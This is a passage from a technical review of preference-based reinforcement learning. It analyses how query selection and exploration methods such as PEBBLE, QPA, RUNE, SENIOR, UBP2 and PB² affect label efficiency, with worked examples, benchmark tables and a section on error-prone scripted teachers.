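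Lee and colleagues attribute the pattern to the difficulty of the tasks. Quadruped may have more comparisons that are rare but important, and Das and colleagues proved that uniform sampling can fail under that condition. The label budget could also explain the pattern. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward on all three locomotion tasks. If uniform sampling does equally well on Walker and Cheetah, no selection rule has much room to improve on it. Even if a selection rule reached the same performance with 200 labels where uniform sampling needed 400, a comparison at 1,400 would not show the difference.

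*B-Pref* contains a fuller test on Quadruped, in which Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE with six selection rules at budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries, ten times per combination. The rules were uniform, disagreement, entropy and coverage-based sampling, plus two hybrids of uncertainty and coverage. They compared the rules by interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs, so that one failed run can't determine the ranking.

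Disagreement and entropy sampling did best, even though they produced more ties when the teacher could declare them. Coverage-based selection did not improve on uniform sampling and took longer to compute. The hybrids did worse than plain uncertainty sampling. This is somewhat surprising, because each session had 100 or 200 questions, with no reward model update between them. The most uncertain pairs in such a large batch could easily be near-copies of one another, and the hybrids should have removed the copies. Either duplication was not a serious problem, or the hybrids measured similarity poorly.

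### How the coverage-based rule measured distance

The measure is suspect. It is the Euclidean distance between the pairs' joined lists of states, and with 50 steps per segment, each list holds thousands of raw positions, speeds and forces. Values on larger scales affect the distance more, whether or not they matter to the task.

The measure is also sensitive to timing. Suppose a leg swings as $a\sin(\omega t)$ in one clip, and a second clip shows the same walk half a cycle later, so the leg follows $-a\sin(\omega t)$. The two clips differ by $2a\sin(\omega t)$ at each step. A third clip, in which the leg is held still in the middle, differs from the first by only $a\sin(\omega t)$. By this measure, two clips of the same walk are twice as far apart as a walk and a standstill. A rule that uses this measure to spread out its queries may collect many phases of one gait.

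The order of the segments within a pair also affects the distance between pairs. $(A, B)$ and $(B, A)$ are the same comparison, but their lists can be far apart. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and expect it to have little effect, since the program will rarely draw the same two segments in both orders. Their reasoning covers only exact repeats, but similar segments can cause the same problem. If the pool contains many similar walks and many similar falls, about half of the walk-and-fall pairs will list the walk first and half will list the fall first, and the rule will treat the two halves as very different.

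Even with a perfect measure, the experiment would provide little evidence about pool coverage, because every agent had the same exploration pretraining and the coverage-based rule only changed which recorded clips the teacher saw. The rule's failure may even be a sign that the pool was already varied. In the earlier walker example, balanced selection saves no labels when half of the pairs differ in uprightness, because random draws are already balanced.

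### The pools drift apart during training

The agents in these comparisons share a pool only at the start. PEBBLE selects its first batch of queries uniformly whatever rule it uses later, as Hu, Li and colleagues note in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The *B-Pref* test had ten labelling sessions, so the rules first affected which queries were selected in the second. Each agent then trained with a reward model learned from the labels its own rule had selected. From the third session on, which accounts for 80% of the labels, each agent drew queries from behaviour that its own earlier queries had helped shape.

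The same applies to every other test here in which the agent keeps acting, because the learned reward guides its exploration after pretraining. A rule may win by picking better pairs or by leading the agent to a better pool of behaviour. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to save labels, but it does matter for deciding whether the savings come from selection or coverage.

### A dataset that cannot grow

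Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) avoided the problem in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* by drawing all their queries from fixed datasets. They began with 5 random pairs on the maze tasks and 50 on the cheetah. In each later round they chose 1 or 10 more pairs and updated the reward models. After 5 to 15 rounds, depending on the task, they scored the whole dataset with the learned reward and trained a policy without further interaction.

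They tested two selection rules with an ensemble of seven reward models. Their disagreement rule counted votes, giving a score of $p(1-p)$ when a share $p$ of the models preferred the first segment. The rule in *B-Pref* instead uses the variance of the predicted probabilities. If four models predict 0.51 and three predict 0.49, the vote is as evenly split as it can be, but the variance of the probabilities is only about 0.0001.

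The other rule chose the pair with the greatest information gain,

$$I = H(\bar P) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(P_i),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a prediction, $P_i$ is the prediction of model $i$, $\bar P$ is the average prediction and $M$ is the number of models. If three models predict 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05, the average is 0.50, with an entropy of 0.69. The models' own entropies average 0.36, so the gain is 0.33. If all three predict 0.50, the gain is zero. Information gain therefore avoids the objection to entropy sampling that it favours pairs whose answers are inherently random.

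The table below covers five datasets. Accuracy is the percentage of unseen pairs that the reward model ranked correctly after ten rounds. Policy scores are averaged over three runs and scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

| Dataset | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, disagreement | Accuracy, information gain | Score, random | Score, disagreement | Score, information gain |
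|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 86.7 | 91.6 | 86.2 | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Medium maze | 68.6 | 78.3 | 82.4 | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| Cheetah, random behaviour | 87.3 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Merging traffic | 84.1 | 88.1 | 86.1 | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Kitchen robot | 97.8 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

Disagreement sampling produced a more accurate reward model than random queries on all five datasets, which is clear evidence that selection can extract more from a fixed pool. The policies did not improve as consistently. In Shin and colleagues' results for merging traffic, random queries led to a much better policy than disagreement sampling despite a less accurate reward model. This contradicts their discussion, where they write that disagreement beat random queries on all five tasks. On the medium maze, information gain gave the most accurate reward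 model but a policy no better than the one from random queries.

Some of the gains also depend on how the scores are averaged and which algorithm trains the policies. With interquartile means, the lead for disagreement sampling falls from 15 points to 7 on the small maze, from 15 to 1 on the medium maze and from 18 to 2 on the cheetah, though it grows on the kitchen task. When Shin and colleagues trained the policies with a different offline algorithm, disagreement sampling scored below random queries on both mazes (54.8 against 87.0 and 33.1 against 41.1), while information gain beat random queries on both. The program finishes the reward model before policy training begins, so the new algorithm can't have affected the queries, only how well the learned rewards translated into behaviour.

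The benefit of selection also depended on the number of initial labels. On the cheetah dataset, disagreement sampling beat random queries by more with 50 initial pairs than with 25 or 100. Shin and colleagues suggest that 25 pairs were too few to train an ensemble with informative disagreements, while 100 were enough to train a good reward model without active selection. If so, uncertainty sampling helps most at a moderate budget, and a test at a single budget can easily miss the benefit.

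The quality of the uncertainty estimate also matters. Dropout, which takes less compute, replaces the ensemble with one network and switches off random parts of it to get varied predictions. With dropout, selecting queries by disagreement produced worse policies than random queries on four of the five datasets, and selecting by information gain did so on all five. But dropout changes the reward model as well as the queries, so poor selection may not fully explain these results.

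### When the reward hardly matters

Shin and colleagues chose these five datasets because many popular ones can't be used to measure reward learning. They replaced every reward in 17 datasets with zero or with the dataset's average reward, then trained policies as usual. On 12 of them, performance fell by less than 20%, their threshold. On a dataset from a moderately skilled hopping robot, the policy scored 1,152 with the true rewards and 1,193 with the average reward at every step.

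The reason is visible in the training rule they used, advantage-weighted regression. It trains the policy to imitate each recorded action with a weight of

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{R - V}{\beta}\right),$$

where $R$ is the total reward that followed the action, $V$ is the usual total from that state and $\beta$ is a constant. If all rewards are zero, then $R$ and $V$ are zero and every weight is 1. The policy simply copies the data, which works well when the recorded behaviour is good. A constant positive reward can even be informative, because it gives more weight to actions that led to longer episodes, and on some tasks a long episode is a sign of success.

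A good score on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence for any selection rule. Disagreement beat random queries on 10 of 11 further datasets, none of which met the threshold, but the margin was less than four points on five of those 10. On one expert dataset where a constant reward did slightly better than the true one, disagreement scored 176 and random queries 104. It is hard to attribute a gap that large to better queries when the reward itself made so little difference. Even the five selected datasets include a doubtful case, the kitchen task, where the true reward and zero reward both scored 0.3 after rounding.

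### Larger pools and incomplete behaviour

Shin and colleagues argue from a small study with people that selection matters more when the pool is larger. Six participants each answered 100 random queries about the medium maze, and the program then picked 15 of those answers for training, either at random or by disagreement. Averaged over the participants, random picks scored 119.8 and disagreement picks 117.3. When all 600 answers were pooled, the scores were 122.5 and 122.6. The effect is plausible, but the change is tiny and rests on one pooled result.

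The pool need not contain the complete behaviour. In one dataset of random movements, a pole on a cart stayed balanced and in view for an average of 23 of every 200 steps. A policy trained on preferences over clips from that dataset raised the average to 111. With another dataset, an agent learned to circle a maze although no recording showed a complete circle, because the policy could join fragments of different trips. Shin and colleagues didn't compare selection rules on these tasks, so the results aren't evidence about selection. They do suggest that a pool has useful coverage if it contains the parts of a behaviour.

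### The case for asking about recent behaviour

Hu and colleagues try to explain results like the traffic one, where a more accurate reward model led to a worse policy. They argue that most selection rules try to improve the reward model everywhere, although the agent can only use improvements near its current behaviour. A query about something the agent did long ago and will probably not do again may be informative about the reward but useless for the next policy update. They call this query-policy misalignment.

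In one illustration, an agent learns to move a point across a plane from (1, 1) to (10, 10) using only eight labels. Uniform and disagreement sampling often picked clips from places that the current policy no longer visited. An agent that asked only about its most recent clips learned faster than agents using either of those methods.

Hu and colleagues support the idea with a simple bound. Let $\epsilon$ be the average error of the learned reward on the states and actions that the current policy visits, and let $\alpha$ be the average error in estimating the Q-function for that learned reward. The estimated long-run value of the current policy's actions is then off by at most

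$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

on average. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward error of 0.01 per step contributes at most 1. Reward errors in places that the policy never visits don't appear at all.

But the bound concerns the value of the current policy. Choosing changes that would improve the policy also requires a reward that is accurate on behaviour the policy doesn't yet show. The theory of Zhang and colleagues gives a different target, because its label error depends on the states that an optimal policy would visit. The two targets agree only when the current policy is already close to the best one. Recent behaviour is the more practical target because the program can find it, whereas the states an optimal policy would visit aren't known in advance.

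### What QPA changes

Hu and colleagues built a method, Query-Policy Alignment (QPA), on top of PEBBLE. It differs from PEBBLE in several ways at once:

| | PEBBLE | QPA |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate pool | latest 100 trajectories | latest 10 trajectories on most tasks |
| Selection within the pool | disagreement | random |
| Reward model | ensemble of three | single network |
| Experience for policy training | whole replay buffer | half from the whole buffer, half recent |
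| Augmentation | none | 20 crops per labelled pair |

The overall gains are large, especially with few labels. The table gives average returns over five runs with a scripted teacher:

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 60 | 205 | 672 |
| Walker-walk | 100 | 389 | 803 |
| Walker-walk | 150 | 571 | 862 |
| Cheetah-run | 60 | 301 | 529 |
| Cheetah-run | 100 | 521 | 653 |
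| Cheetah-run | 140 | 499 | 648 |

QPA outperformed PEBBLE with less than half as many labels on Walker-walk (60 versus 150) and Cheetah-run (60 versus 140). It also beat PEBBLE on Cheetah-run with 100 labels from two people. The gains were less certain on other tasks. On Quadruped-walk with 1,000 labels, QPA's return was 670 and PEBBLE's was 491, but each had a standard deviation of about 300. On drawer opening, QPA succeeded 65% of the time and PEBBLE 58%, with standard deviations above 40 percentage points.

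These totals can't be credited to selection, because the crops reuse labels and the extra recent experience improves policy learning. Hu and colleagues therefore added the parts to PEBBLE one at a time. Recent queries alone improved the results, and recent experience without recent queries helped slightly on some tasks. Combining the two was essential to the method's success. The crops helped in most cases.

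They also compared PEBBLE with and without recent queries on Walker-walk, Walker-run and Cheetah-run, leaving out the other additions. The recent queries considerably improved performance on all three. *PEBBLE* had found no benefit from uncertainty sampling on Walker-walk and Cheetah-run with 1,400 labels. Here those tasks had only 100 labels, which left room for the choice of clips to improve performance.

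Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recency, because the two methods differ in both the pool and the selection rule. Aligned selection, as Hu and colleagues define it, picks at random from recent trajectories, while PEBBLE ranks pairs from a larger pool by disagreement. Disagreement sampling within the latest ten trajectories might do even better than random selection there, or noise in the disagreement estimates might account for part of PEBBLE's deficit.

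### How much old behaviour to ask about

Hu and colleagues ran the cleanest test of recency by changing only where QPA's queries came from. They took 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole replay buffer and the rest from recent trajectories. On their locomotion tasks, both versions did worse than taking every query from recent trajectories. They conclude that searching old experience for high-reward clips finds them only by chance and wastes labels.

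This is the strongest evidence here against collecting more varied behaviour for its own sake. Storing more varied behaviour does not save labels if the teacher spends time on behaviour that no longer matters to the agent. An on-policy method such as that of Christiano and colleagues avoids this problem because it discards old experience.

The result could also mean that recent queries improve coverage. Suppose the agent completes 20 new episodes before each of ten labelling sessions, and the program picks clips at random from the latest 100 episodes. The first 20 episodes then supply all the clips in the first session, half in the second, a third in the third, and so on until they leave the pool after the fifth. In total, they supply about 23% of the clips, while the last 20 episodes supply only 2%. If each session instead uses only the newest 20 episodes, each set supplies 10%. The reward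 model still learns from early behaviour because the labels accumulate, but it doesn't keep getting new labels for that behaviour. Disagreement sampling could also reduce the imbalance by avoiding behaviour that the models have already learned to evaluate, but it isn't guaranteed to do so.

If a shortage of late labels were the only problem, asking more questions later in training should also help. *B-Pref* tested a schedule that started with half the usual number of queries per session and increased it over time, and another that started with twice the usual number and decreased it. Neither brought a large gain in most environments. These tests used larger budgets and still drew on older behaviour, so they don't contradict the results for QPA. They do suggest that the timing of the questions matters less than their relevance to the current policy.

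A pool can also be too narrow. Hu and colleagues found that small pools generally did better than a pool of 50 trajectories, which brought no improvement on Quadruped-run, but that reducing the pool from ten trajectories to five did not always help. They suggest that clips from so few episodes are too similar to make informative comparisons. Driss and colleagues see the same weakness in training a single policy.

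QPA also relies on the agent to keep producing new behaviour. Its learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, rewards the policy for keeping its actions partly random. When Hu and colleagues removed this reward, performance fell. Part of the drop may come from weaker policy learning, since the same randomness helps agents that learn from a true reward. But the drop also fits their distinction between two kinds of exploration, in which the agent should try unfamiliar actions while the teacher should judge what the agent is doing now.

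## Steering exploration while labels are being collected

Exploration pretraining ends before the teacher has answered any queries, so it can't favour behaviour that matters to the teacher. After the first labelling session, the reward model contains some evidence about what the teacher wants, and the agent can use that evidence to choose which unfamiliar behaviour to try next. That behaviour then enters the candidate pool for later sessions.

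### A bonus for uncertain rewards

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use disagreement among PEBBLE's three reward models to guide exploration. Under their method, RUNE, the agent earns the average of the models' scores plus a bonus for the spread between them:

$$r^{\text{total}} = \hat r_{\text{mean}}(s,a) + \beta_t\, \hat r_{\text{std}}(s,a), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0(1-\rho)^t.$$

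Here $\hat r_{\text{std}}$ is the standard deviation of the three scores, $t$ counts training steps, and the weight $\beta_0$ is 0.05.

Suppose the models score one action at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and another at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Both average 0.5, but the standard deviations are 0.08 and 0.33. Adding the bonus gives total rewards of 0.504 and 0.516, so the agent favours the second action, on which the models disagree more. If the first action's average were just 0.02 higher, the agent would favour the first. Scores lie between −1 and 1, so the bonus can never exceed about 0.05 and mainly affects choices between behaviours that the models rate almost equally.

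The weight on the bonus also decays during training. Liang and colleagues tried decay rates $\rho$ of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, which halve the weight about every 700, 7,000 and 70,000 steps, respectively. After each update of the reward models, the program recalculates the average and the bonus for everything in the replay buffer.

RUNE uses uncertainty to influence which clips the agent produces, while disagreement sampling uses the same kind of uncertainty to choose among existing clips. Suppose a walker has so far moved only with a stoop. The three reward models started from different random weights, and no label has yet made them agree about upright walking. If the agent straightens up by chance, it may earn a bonus and do so more often. Disagreement sampling can then send clips of upright walking to the teacher, whose answers bring the models into agreement and remove the bonus. The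 selection rule depends on exploration to supply those clips, and the agent depends on the answers to move on to other behavior.

Both methods also work poorly when all three models agree on a wrong answer, because disagreement sampling is unlikely to correct the error and the agent gets no bonus for trying alternatives.

### Success with half the labels

Liang and colleagues added RUNE to PEBBLE on six robot-arm tasks and to Preference PPO on a seventh. PEBBLE used disagreement sampling both with and without RUNE, so only the exploration changed. The table gives final success rates, with standard deviations over five runs. The last column shows each method's success rate without RUNE but with twice as many labels.

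| Task | Labels | Without RUNE | With RUNE | Without RUNE, twice the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 0.98 ± 0.08 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.90 ± 0.14 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 0.64 ± 0.45 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 0.66 ± 0.42 |
| Door Open | 2,000 | 0.90 ± 0.20 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Door Close | 500 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
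| Window Close | 500 | 0.86 ± 0.28 | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 0.94 ± 0.08 |
| Button Press (Preference PPO) | 10,000 | 0.35 ± 0.31 | 0.51 ± 0.27 | 0.46 ± 0.20 |

Most of the individual gaps are weak evidence. Four perfect runs and one complete failure would give exactly 0.80 ± 0.40, so the whole difference on Door Close could come from one run. The overall pattern is more convincing, because on all seven tasks RUNE did at least as well as the original method did with twice the labels. That doesn't mean RUNE halves the number of labels needed, because doubling the labels without RUNE raised success by only 0.08 on average. When extra labels help so little, even a small gain in success looks like a large saving in labels.

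In a second test, Liang and colleagues measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, using a distance that ignores differences in scale. On the Door Open task, RUNE's learned reward was closer to the true reward and approached it faster. This supports the coverage explanation better than the success rates do, since a bonus could improve success just by helping the policy learn. With the selection rule and the number of labels fixed, a more accurate reward model suggests that the teacher saw more useful clips. However, the test used states visited by a random policy, so it is weak evidence of accuracy near successful behaviour.

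Later results for RUNE are mixed. Ni and colleagues added its bonus to Meta-Reward-Net (MRN), a method that also adjusts the reward model according to how well the resulting Q-function fits the labels. With disagreement sampling in both versions, the bonus raised success on all six arm tasks, from an average of 54% to 70%. But when Driss and colleagues tested RUNE on two navigation tasks with 4 to 20 labels, it did worse than PEBBLE in six of eight settings. With so few labels, the reward models may disagree mostly because of their random starting weights. Shin and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the weak results of disagreement sampling when it started from few labels.

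### Adding selection and exploration separately

SENIOR, the method of Ni and colleagues, has one component for query selection and one for exploration. The selection component takes a random batch of pairs of clips and keeps the 30% in which the robot's hand moves most. It measures movement by estimating how densely the hand's positions cluster within each clip, since a hand that barely moves produces a dense cluster. From the remaining pairs, it picks those whose two clips differ most in their main direction of movement.

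The exploration component rewards the agent for returning to positions that are common in the preference data but that it has rarely visited lately:

$$g(p) = \frac{\hat f_{\mathcal P}(p)}{\hat f_{\mathcal E}(p)}.$$

The numerator is the density of hand positions near $p$ in the preference data, and the denominator is their density in the agent's recent experience. The program rescales $g$ to lie between 0 and 1 and adds it to the learned reward with a weight that starts at 0.1 and decays. Suppose a position near a door lock has densities of 0.6 and 0.2, and one above the table has 0.1 and 0.5. The ratios are 3 and 0.2, so the agent gets a much larger bonus for returning to the lock. A position that no labelled clip has reached gets almost no bonus, however unfamiliar it is. RUNE can reward such a position if its models' predictions differ there.

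In Ni and colleagues' ablation, each component alone improved on MRN, though which one helped more depended on the task. They published the results for each component alone as learning curves, so exact figures exist only for MRN without either component and with both. The table adds MRN with RUNE's bonus, which changes exploration but not selection. It gives final success rates over five runs:

| Task | MRN | MRN with RUNE's bonus | MRN with both parts of SENIOR |
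|---|---|---|---|
| Door Lock | 60% | 76% | 98% |
| Window Close | 66% | 80% | 100% |
| Handle Press | 62% | 76% | 100% |
| Window Open | 44% | 78% | 90% |
| Door Open | 38% | 42% | 100% |
| Door Unlock | 52% | 66% | 96% |
| Average | 54% | 70% | 97% |

The full method changes the selection rule, so its 43-point gain can't be credited to exploration. The ablation without the new selection rule is a cleaner test. If it kept MRN's disagreement sampling, its advantage over MRN came from the exploration component. But that component also draws 30% of the policy's training data from a separate buffer of recent experience, so part of the gain may come from better policy learning instead of better queries.

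The selection rule also depends on knowledge of the task. The position of the hand matters in nearly every arm task, but it would be a poor summary of how a four-legged robot walks. The measure of direction finds the line along which the hand mainly moves, but not which way the hand travels along it, so pushing a door open and pulling it shut can look like the same movement.

### Planning under uncertainty

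An agent trained with RUNE learns about the bonus only from states it has already visited. The agent in *UBP2* learns a model of the environment and can estimate the uncertainty of a course of action before trying it. At each step, the program simulates many short action sequences and looks for the one with the highest value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\big(\mu^r_t + \lambda_r\sigma^r_t + \lambda_d\sigma^d_t\big) + \gamma^H\big(\mu^q_H + \lambda_q\sigma^q_H\big).$$

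Here $\mu^r$ and $\sigma^r$ are the predicted reward and its uncertainty, and $\sigma^d$ is the uncertainty about the next state. Similarly, $\mu^q$ and $\sigma^q$ are the predicted value of continuing beyond the last simulated step and its uncertainty. The program adjusts the three weights $\lambda$ automatically. The agent carries out only the first action, then plans again. Once the labels run out, it switches to a learned policy without these bonuses.

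UBP2 also has its own selection rule, and a test on ten arm tasks gives the closest numerical comparison between selection and exploration. The table shows the average for all ten tasks and the results for four. Success is a percentage averaged over all of training.

| Task | Neither | Exploration bonuses only | Bonuses and selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep Into | 1.1 | 11.2 | 36.4 |
| Drawer Open | 43.7 | 68.2 | 77.7 |
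| Window Close | 74.7 | 89.8 | 93.1 |
| Door Unlock | 85.2 | 76.0 | 85.8 |
| Average of ten tasks | 62.6 | 69.3 | 76.1 |

Adding the bonuses alone raised the average by 6.7 points, and adding the selection rule on top of them raised it by another 6.8. As with SENIOR, which part helped more depended on the task. Selection added more on Sweep Into, and exploration added more on Drawer Open. No version used the selection rule without any bonuses, so the test doesn't show whether the two parts reinforce each other. The nearest versions combined the selection rule with just one of the three bonuses, and averaged 67.7 with reward uncertainty, 70.8 with uncertainty about the next state and 72.5 with value uncertainty. Standard errors were often around 10 points on the harder tasks, so the near-tie between the two gains is only approximate.

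It is also unclear why the selection rule worked. The published procedure ranks each pair by the mean plus the standard deviation of the models' predicted probabilities that the first segment wins. Three predictions of 0.99 give a score of 0.99, whereas predictions of 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05 give 0.50 + 0.37, or 0.87. The rule therefore ranks a pair on which the models confidently agree above one on which they disagree sharply. Swapping the segments of the first pair would lower its score to 0.01, although the question is the same. Even so, the rule did better than disagreement or entropy sampling on the harder arm tasks tested. It may have helped by selecting clips of successful behaviour rather than by resolving uncertainty.

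RUNE averaged 60.8 on these tasks, less than UBP2 did with both its bonuses and its selection rule removed. UBP2's learned model and planner could therefore account for much of its lead over RUNE, so the lead isn't evidence for better exploration.

### Several policies in place of one

PB², the method of Driss and colleagues, widens the pool by training three policies at once. One of them, the anchor, maximises only the learned reward. The other two also earn a bonus for being recognisable:

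$$r_i = \hat r(s,a) + \lambda\,\big[\log q(i \mid s) - \log \tfrac13\big].$$

Here $q(i \mid s)$ is a classifier's estimate of the probability that policy $i$ produced state $s$. If the classifier gives the second policy a probability of 90%, the bracket is 0.99 for that policy, and if it gives every policy the same probability, the bracket is zero. On the walking tasks $\lambda$ is 0.25, so the bonus in the first case is about 0.25 before the program rescales it. A policy receives the bonus only while its predicted return is at least 90% of the anchor's.

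After each labelling session, the other two policies copy the anchor's networks and receive no bonus for about 5,000 steps. This lets all three policies learn from the new labels before they start to diverge again.

PB² picks its queries at random from the recent trajectories of all three policies. QPA also picks at random from recent trajectories, so comparing the two keeps the selection rule much the same while changing the pool. PEBBLE and RUNE select queries differently, so comparisons with them isolate the effect of the pool less well. Driss and colleagues also tested a population without the diversity bonus, in which each policy followed its own reward model. The table gives average returns over five runs. In the open-field task, returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

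| Task | Labels | PB² | Population without bonus | QPA | PEBBLE | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open field | 4 | −211 | −321 | −406 | −324 | −360 |
| Open field | 6 | −141 | −168 | −285 | −156 | −205 |
| Open field | 8 | −179 | −214 | −235 | −196 | −251 |
| Open field | 10 | −127 | −116 | −112 | −165 | −147 |
| Maze | 8 | 19 | 30 | 31 | 33 | 36 |
| Maze | 12 | 85 | 73 | 64 | 81 | 58 |
| Maze | 16 | 132 | 118 | 116 | 91 | 66 |
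| Maze | 20 | 146 | 107 | 111 | 98 | 90 |

PB² did best in six of the eight settings, but scores varied widely between runs. In the maze with 12 labels, for example, PB² scored 85 ± 45 and QPA 64 ± 55. In the open field, PB² did worse with eight labels than with six, which indicates how noisy the results are.

One maze example shows how a population of policies can save labels. After the same first four labels, the reward models of PB² and QPA both assigned high reward to a dead end in the upper left. QPA's agent kept going there, so its later queries compared similar trajectories, and it was still stuck after 20 labels. By 12 labels, one of PB²'s three policies had found a better route. The teacher could then compare that route with the others, and by 16 labels all three policies were following it. Better query selection could not have helped QPA unless its single agent had first tried the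 better route.

The advantage was much smaller on the walking tasks, where PB² and QPA performed about equally with 100 to 1,000 labels and a perfect teacher. PB² performed better when the teacher answered close comparisons at random, but this is a different benefit. When labels are accurate and less scarce, a single policy may produce enough variety. A population of three also needs three times as much experience, because every policy acts throughout training.

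On the walking tasks, the population without the bonus did about as well as QPA. Driss and colleagues conclude that the population's reward models were too similar to lead the policies in different directions. In an open-field illustration, the models' scores looked nearly the same and the policies' paths overlapped heavily. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues rely on reward functions drawn at random from those still plausible, and an ordinary ensemble may be a poor substitute. The same problem would weaken RUNE, because RUNE's bonus disappears if the models agree before the teacher's labels justify it.

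### Whether the variety has to be relevant

New behaviour can increase the number of labels needed if it differs only in ways the teacher ignores. In the earlier walker example, a quarter of the pairs differed in uprightness, so uniform sampling needed 400 queries to get 100 labels about it. Suppose exploration doubles the pool by adding pairs that differ only in how the arms swing, which doesn't affect the reward. Only an eighth of the pairs now differ in uprightness, so uniform sampling needs 800 queries. A balanced selector, which cycles through queries about speed, uprightness and arm swing, needs 300 instead of 200, so selection reduces the number of extra queries from 400 to 100.

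A bonus based on reward uncertainty should avoid some of this waste. Once the teacher's answers show that arm swing doesn't matter, the reward models' predictions about it should agree and the bonus should disappear. A bonus for unfamiliar states would continue to reward new arm movements.

Liang and colleagues compared RUNE with three bonuses that ignore the teacher's answers. The first rewarded states far from those already visited, much like PEBBLE's pretraining reward. The second rewarded disagreement among five models that predict the next state, and the third rewarded the prediction error of a single such model. All three helped PEBBLE learn faster on various tasks, so more varied exploration was useful even when the teacher's answers didn't guide it. RUNE learned faster than all three on every task they compared.

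The comparison measured learning speed in environment steps and did not vary the label budget, so it doesn't show how many labels each bonus saves. It also started every bonus with a weight of 0.05. RUNE's bonus depends on scores between −1 and 1, while the others depend on distances or errors in the units of the state, so a weight that suits RUNE may be too large or too small for them.

Ni and colleagues argue that reward uncertainty can be a poor guide to exploration. They mapped where the robot's hand went on the Door Lock task. Within 200,000 steps, SENIOR's exploration had concentrated around the lock, while RUNE's showed no clear focus there. RUNE's final success rate on that task was 54%, against 82% for PEBBLE. But the two methods also used different selection rules, entropy sampling for PEBBLE and disagreement sampling for RUNE. When Ni and colleagues added RUNE's bonus to MRN without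 changing the selection rule, success on the same task rose from 60% to 76%.

The ablation in *UBP2* suggests the opposite. With the selection rule in place, removing the reward-uncertainty bonus lowered average success only from 76.1 to 75.5, while removing the bonus for uncertainty about the next state lowered it to 69.8. So the bonus with no direct connection to the teacher's preferences mattered more. But UBP2 also needs an accurate model of the environment for planning, and exploring states it can't predict improves that model whether or not the teacher sees the clips. The result may therefore not hold for agents that don't plan.

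A test with language models also suggests that variety alone helps only a little. *T-POP* (2025) adapts a model's responses to one user through pairwise comparisons. Favouring words the language model was uncertain about improved the score by only 0.02 over random exploration. *T-POP* instead favours responses that should reveal the most about the user's reward function.

The amount of exploration matters as well as its direction. In PB², a diversity weight of 0.25 worked best on Walker-walk with 100 labels, while weights of 0 and 1 did worse. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar pattern for language models, where a moderate bonus for poorly covered responses gave the best results and a very large one slightly lowered the final reward.

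Relevance can also mean closeness to what the agent already does. *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that reward models are reliable on behaviour similar to their training data but fail on behaviour just outside it, where the next policy update is likely to lead. The agent therefore explores rarely sampled behaviour near its current policy, and the teacher sees a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar clips. The method outperformed its baselines on continuous control tasks, but it changes both exploration and selection, so its overall gain can't be credited to coverage alone.

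## What changes when the teacher makes mistakes

Almost every experiment so far used a scripted teacher that never makes mistakes. If people make mistakes mainly on pairs whose true rewards are nearly equal, and uncertainty sampling tends to pick such pairs, those experiments overstate the benefit of uncertainty sampling.

### Error rates on close and distant pairs

Suppose a teacher's answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the true rewards. If the two segments' total rewards differ by $\Delta$, the teacher picks the worse one with probability $1/(1+e^{\Delta})$. This probability is 45% for a gap of 0.2 and just under 5% for a gap of 3. A majority vote on the pair with the 0.2 gap would need about 280 answers to be as reliable as a single answer on the pair with the gap of 3.

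The close pair can still be a good question. Getting its order wrong loses only 0.2 in reward, and each answer also gives information about the size of the gap. If the answers follow the formula, that information is proportional to $P(1-P)$, which is 0.248 for the close pair and 0.045 for the distant one. By this measure the close pair is over five times as informative, for the same reason that large gaps inflate $\kappa$ in REGIME's label bound.

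The main problem is a teacher who can't see small differences between segments and so picks one at random. Those answers carry almost no information about which segment is better or by how much.

*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) distinguishes two ways wrong labels can hurt uncertainty sampling in ordinary classification. Uncertainty sampling may collect more wrong labels because it selects hard cases. Even if the number of wrong labels is the same, errors concentrated on hard cases may do more damage than errors scattered at random.

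### Five imperfect teachers

In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues changed the perfect scripted teacher in one respect at a time:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Random | follows the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it errs mostly on close pairs |
| Mistaken | gives the wrong answer to 10% of queries, whatever the gap |
| Short-sighted | gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next, so the last 10 of 50 steps carry about two-thirds of the weight |
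| Skipping | discards a pair if neither segment reaches a minimum reward |
| Tie-giving | declares a tie if the totals differ by less than a threshold |

The thresholds for skips and ties are each 10% of the average segment's current return. For an agent with a return of 600 over 1,000 steps, an average 50-step segment has a return of 30, so both thresholds are 3.

PEBBLE and Preference PPO both did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and tie-giving teachers, but often did poorly with the random and mistaken ones. Label smoothing, which treats every label as 95% certain, barely helped against the mistaken teacher.

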